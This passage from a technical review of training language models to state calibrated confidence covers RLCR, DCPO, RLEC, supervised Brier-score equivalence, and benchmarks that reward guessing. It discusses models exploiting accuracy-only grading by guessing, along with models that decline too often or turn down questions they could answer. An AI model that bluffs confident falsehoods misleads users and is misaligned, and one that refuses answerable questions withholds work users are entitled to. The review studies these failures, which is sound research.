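| RLCR, stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO, stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary correctness training and had the lowest ECE, but its average ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's. Its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. Its average accuracy was 3.9 points below that in the first row but only 0.9 points below that in the second, where the correctness-trained model also had to state its confidence.

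Compared with the correctness-trained model that stated its confidence, RLCR was less accurate on the two AIME exams and more accurate on the three easier tests. This fits the weak incentive on hard questions, but the AIME differences are uncertain because each exam has only 30 problems.

Programming tests give better evidence that RLCR can reduce accuracy. Average accuracy across three of them was 51.4% with the correctness reward, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO. Average ECE was 0.287, 0.186 and 0.175, respectively. RLCR's average drop in accuracy was smaller in the other studies. It was less than one point in the study by Damani and colleagues, and at most about two points on any test in the study by Tan, Lin and colleagues.

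Applying DCPO's rewards to the whole reply lowered accuracy on the mathematics tests from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. RLCR also applies its reward to the whole reply but had an ECE of 0.139, so doing this doesn't always harm calibration. Removing the individual result from DCPO's target raised ECE to 0.209, while removing the shared hit rate raised it only to 0.138 but lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

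*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also concludes that correcting confidence after training is insufficient, because its separate confidence predictor had an average ECE of 0.271. That predictor was a small network that used only statistics of the generated tokens. Damani and colleagues' classifiers, which used a 7B model to process the whole question and answer, did much better on familiar questions.

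### The same gradient from a supervised loss

When a model chooses from a list of options, it can learn calibrated probabilities by reinforcement learning or by an ordinary supervised loss, and the two methods can follow the same gradient. Suppose the model samples option k with probability π_k and earns y_k − π_k, where y_k is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Reinforcement learning multiplies this reward by the gradient of log π_k. Because π_k · ∇log π_k equals ∇π_k, the average update is

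Σ_k π_k (y_k − π_k) ∇log π_k = Σ_k (y_k − π_k) ∇π_k = −½ ∇ Σ_k (π_k − y_k)²

The last expression is the gradient step that reduces half the Brier score summed over the options. This reward acts on the probability the model assigns to an answer, whereas RLCR's reward acts on the confidence the model states.

In the earlier two-option questions, for example, the preferred option is right 60% of the time. If the model assigns that option a probability of 90%, choosing it gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and choosing the other gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training therefore lowers the preferred option's probability until it reaches 60%.

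Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Narrow Decision Models* that when labels are available, training directly on a proper scoring rule reaches the same optimum as using it as a reinforcement learning reward, without the sampling noise. A supervised loss calculates the sum over options exactly, while reinforcement learning estimates it from a few samples. This advantage holds for stated confidence, where ConfTuner's loss already covers every level at once, but not for the reasoning that leads to an answer, because it is impossible to sum over every chain of reasoning.

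In October 2026, Gan, Lee and Kang compared the two kinds of training in *SanSi*. Their model applies the same layers up to eight times, then returns a probability for each listed option without generating text. They trained one version for 1,000 steps on cross-entropy plus the Brier score. They switched the other to reinforcement learning after the first 200 steps, using the reward above and sampling 32 options for every question. Each figure is an average over three runs.

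| Measure | Supervised loss | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Wrong answers with probability of at least 0.8 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| AUROC, evidence present against missing | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Unanswerable questions given a firm answer | 17.5% | 21.6% |

Accuracy and the ranking of right and wrong answers were almost the same, as the equivalence predicts. Reinforcement learning gave a lower ECE in all three runs, but it was slightly worse at detecting when the evidence needed for an answer was missing.

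The lower ECE may have little to do with reinforcement learning, because the supervised loss also contained cross-entropy. A version trained on cross-entropy alone had an ECE of 0.104, higher than that of either model in the table, so the cross-entropy term may have raised confidence. A supervised model trained only on the Brier score would separate the effects of the loss and the training method, but Gan and colleagues report no such model.

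Temperature scaling made a larger difference than the choice between the two methods. Fitting a single temperature on about 2,200 labelled questions cut the supervised model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.026. When the labelled questions came only from the training sources, temperature scaling helped less, lowering ECE on the remaining test questions from 0.098 to 0.060. Averaging the probabilities from the model's eight passes, which needs no labels, lowered ECE to 0.049 on the same questions.

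## Whether confident errors become rarer

Users want fewer wrong answers that look safe to trust, and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 95% confidence and gets 700 right. If "confident" means above 90%, it makes 300 confident errors. Rescaling every confidence to 70% eliminates those confident errors and lowers ECE from 0.25 to 0, but the model still gets 300 questions wrong. The 700 right answers also fall below the threshold, so a user who acts only on answers above 90% has none to act on.

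Suppose instead that training teaches the model to give 95% confidence to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 32.5% to the other 400, of which 130 are right.

| Confidence | Right, above 90% | Wrong, above 90% | Right, below 90% | Wrong, below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| 95% on 600 answers, 32.5% on 400 | 570 | 30 | 130 | 270 |

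The models in the last two rows are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but their AUROCs are 0.5 and 0.86. Only the second model, which tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, lets the user avoid nine tenths of the confident errors while keeping four fifths of the confident right answers.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, sort answers into the same four groups, with the dividing line at 50%. They look for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) behind each group, then switch some off without retraining the model. Switching off only the heads linked to confident errors cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 60% to 20%. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so this doesn't prove that confident errors and confident right answers depend on the same heads. Switching off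 a more selective set of six to eight heads kept accuracy at 61%, with an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling.

Few training studies count confident errors directly. Huang and colleagues counted them in a study that capped the DPO gap. A fall in that count means little without the number of confident right answers. More often, researchers let the model decline to answer, then report how many right and wrong answers remain.

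### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Even a calibrated model will state falsehoods if it never declines to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Apart from small correction terms, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It may correctly spread its probability over all 365 dates, but sampling produces one date, and the reader sees no sign of doubt.

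Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit, and very little. Models therefore do better by guessing than by saying they don't know, as they do under the correctness reward.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined 63.2%. Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told that only right answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so declining those questions had been sensible.

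As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. Awarding 0.75 points for declining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. They want existing tests to state the rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high.

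They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives the percentages of SimpleQA questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, calculated from the reported scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Without the check: right / wrong / declined | With the check: right / wrong / declined |
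|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude. It also reduced correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check requires extra computation for each question but no training, which makes it a useful alternative to compare with any calibration penalty.

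The models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but telling them about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this marking rule into a training reward. Their goal, which they call behavioural calibration, is for the model to answer only when its chance of being right reaches a threshold set by the user. In their most direct version, they drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and used the marks as the reward. This failed because the trained Qwen3 4B model declined to answer at nearly the same rate whatever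 the threshold, and declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to a question. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are refusals. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1 for each wrong answer and +1 for each refusal at both thresholds. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards, so this rescaling removed nearly all the information about the size of the penalty.

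The RLEC method subtracts the average but skips the division. In the same example, the values become −0.5 and +0.5 at the 50% threshold and −4.5 and +4.5 at 90%. Very high thresholds could then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b. This factor is always positive, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the rate of declining to answer swung sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish the thresholds.

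He and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, then tested it on eight question sets covering mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained with the correctness reward or with a fixed penalty for errors barely responded to the threshold.

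If those averages pool all the questions, wrong answers fell from 26% to 10% of the total and right answers from 55% to 41%. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have left 16% wrong and 35% right. So the model picked out some of its likely errors, but its 81% accuracy on the questions it answered was still well short of the 90% requested.

The next table compares RLEC with the correctness reward and RLCR. He et al. made the RLCR model decline whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. At threshold t, the score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

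| Model and reward | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, correctness | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B, correctness | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Both methods scored higher than the correctness reward and lost almost no accuracy. RLCR's shortfall of 0.090 on the smaller model is probably an artefact, because the formula gives exactly that figure if the model answers no questions at the 90% threshold and the evaluation counts this as zero accuracy. The same 0.090 appears for grade-school mathematics, where the model got 93% of the questions right. Without this artefact, RLCR would have had almost no shortfall, as well as the higher score.

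He and colleagues also plotted risk-coverage curves for the two 30B models. When RLEC and RLCR answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLEC's main advantage was that it could decline more questions when the user wanted high reliability. Following a threshold therefore seems to require much the same ability to recognise errors as stating a confidence level does.

Neither method helped much with obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the 30B RLEC model answered only 8% of the questions correctly. Its average score rose from −0.309 under the correctness reward to −0.132, so it avoided many errors. But the average shortfall barely changed, from 0.372 to 0.368, which means the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

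A model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models that look up documents before answering, examined questions that a model declined on some attempts. On many of these questions, the model's other attempts were mostly wrong, but on some they were right more than half the time, and on a few they were nearly always right. The paper therefore adjusts the reward for declining each question based on how well the model can answer it.

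### Stating confidence first and choosing a threshold later

After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues trained the model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. One version used the same reward as RLCR, and another used a logarithmic reward that puts more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%.

A third source of confidence needed no change to the reward. The training used PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates the chance that the answer is right.

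Wu and colleagues trained the assistant version of Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They report how often the model was either right with at least 50% confidence or wrong with less than 50%. The remaining answers were either confident errors or right answers given with low confidence, so their share, shown in the last column, is an upper limit on the rate of confident errors.

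| Reward and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | SmoothECE | Wrong with at least 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, stated | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | at most 61% |
| Same as RLCR, stated | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | at most 22% |
| Logarithmic, stated | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 | at most 23% |
| Correctness, critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | at most 20% |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | at most 28% |

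The model trained only on correctness nearly always stated high confidence, so it was probably close to its 61% limit. The RLCR reward lowered the limit to 22% without reducing accuracy. The RLCR-trained model must have answered at least 18% of the problems correctly with at least 50% confidence, so it didn't achieve this by doubting everything. Uniform rescaling also could not have raised AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902.

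However, the critic did about as well as the trained confidence, and its model had no calibration term in its reward. A developer who keeps the critic after training could use it to flag doubtful answers, but would have to run a second network. With only 100 problems, the small differences between them may be noise.

The models were trained only on mathematics, so SimpleQA was a hard test of transfer. Before training, Qwen3 4B answered 6.2% of the questions correctly, and up to 86% of its answers were errors stated with at least 50% confidence. The RLCR reward lowered that upper bound to 46% and raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. But accuracy was only 5.8%, so at least 40% of its answers were still confident errors. Wu and colleagues do not report stated-confidence results on SimpleQA after training for correctness alone, so some of the gain could have come from the mathematics practice.

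On SimpleQA, the critic ranked answers better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.734, but its calibration error was larger (a SmoothECE of 0.665, compared with 0.459). Wu and colleagues' statement that the critic transferred less well is therefore true only of its confidence level. Because the critic ranks answers well but is too confident overall, it is a good candidate for rescaling on a few labelled factual questions.

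They also trained models to give a confidence for each step of a solution, so that a user could see which step to check. The answer key covered only the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one figure. Multiplying ten confidences of 80% gives about 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, but each step still looks fairly safe to the user. If the combined figure is the lowest confidence instead, at least one step has to drop to 11% to reach the same figure.

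When GPT-5 judged the steps on BeyondAIME, the lowest-confidence method raised AUROC from 0.617 to 0.788, and the multiplication method raised it to 0.741. The practical gain was smaller, with the lowest-confidence method reducing the upper limit on steps that were wrong but had at least 50% confidence from 44% to 38%.

### What leading laboratories report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the system cards leading laboratories publish to describe how they tested a new model rarely show whether its confidence is reliable. The laboratories do report on false statements. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for factual errors, factual errors in several languages, and questions built on false premises. According to Kalai and colleagues, the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This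 score rewards declining to answer when the chance of being right is below 50%.

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The guidelines don't set an exact penalty for wrong answers. The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests, 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's claims were false, compared with 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's, and the share of replies with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. These figures don't separate confident claims from hedged ones, so the improvement could reflect better knowledge, more caution or both.

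Public descriptions of training are even less specific. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes reducing hallucinations as a core training objective, and its definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. A developer could pursue that goal with a calibration penalty, a reward for declining to answer, or better training examples. Readers can't tell from lower error rates alone which of these a developer used.
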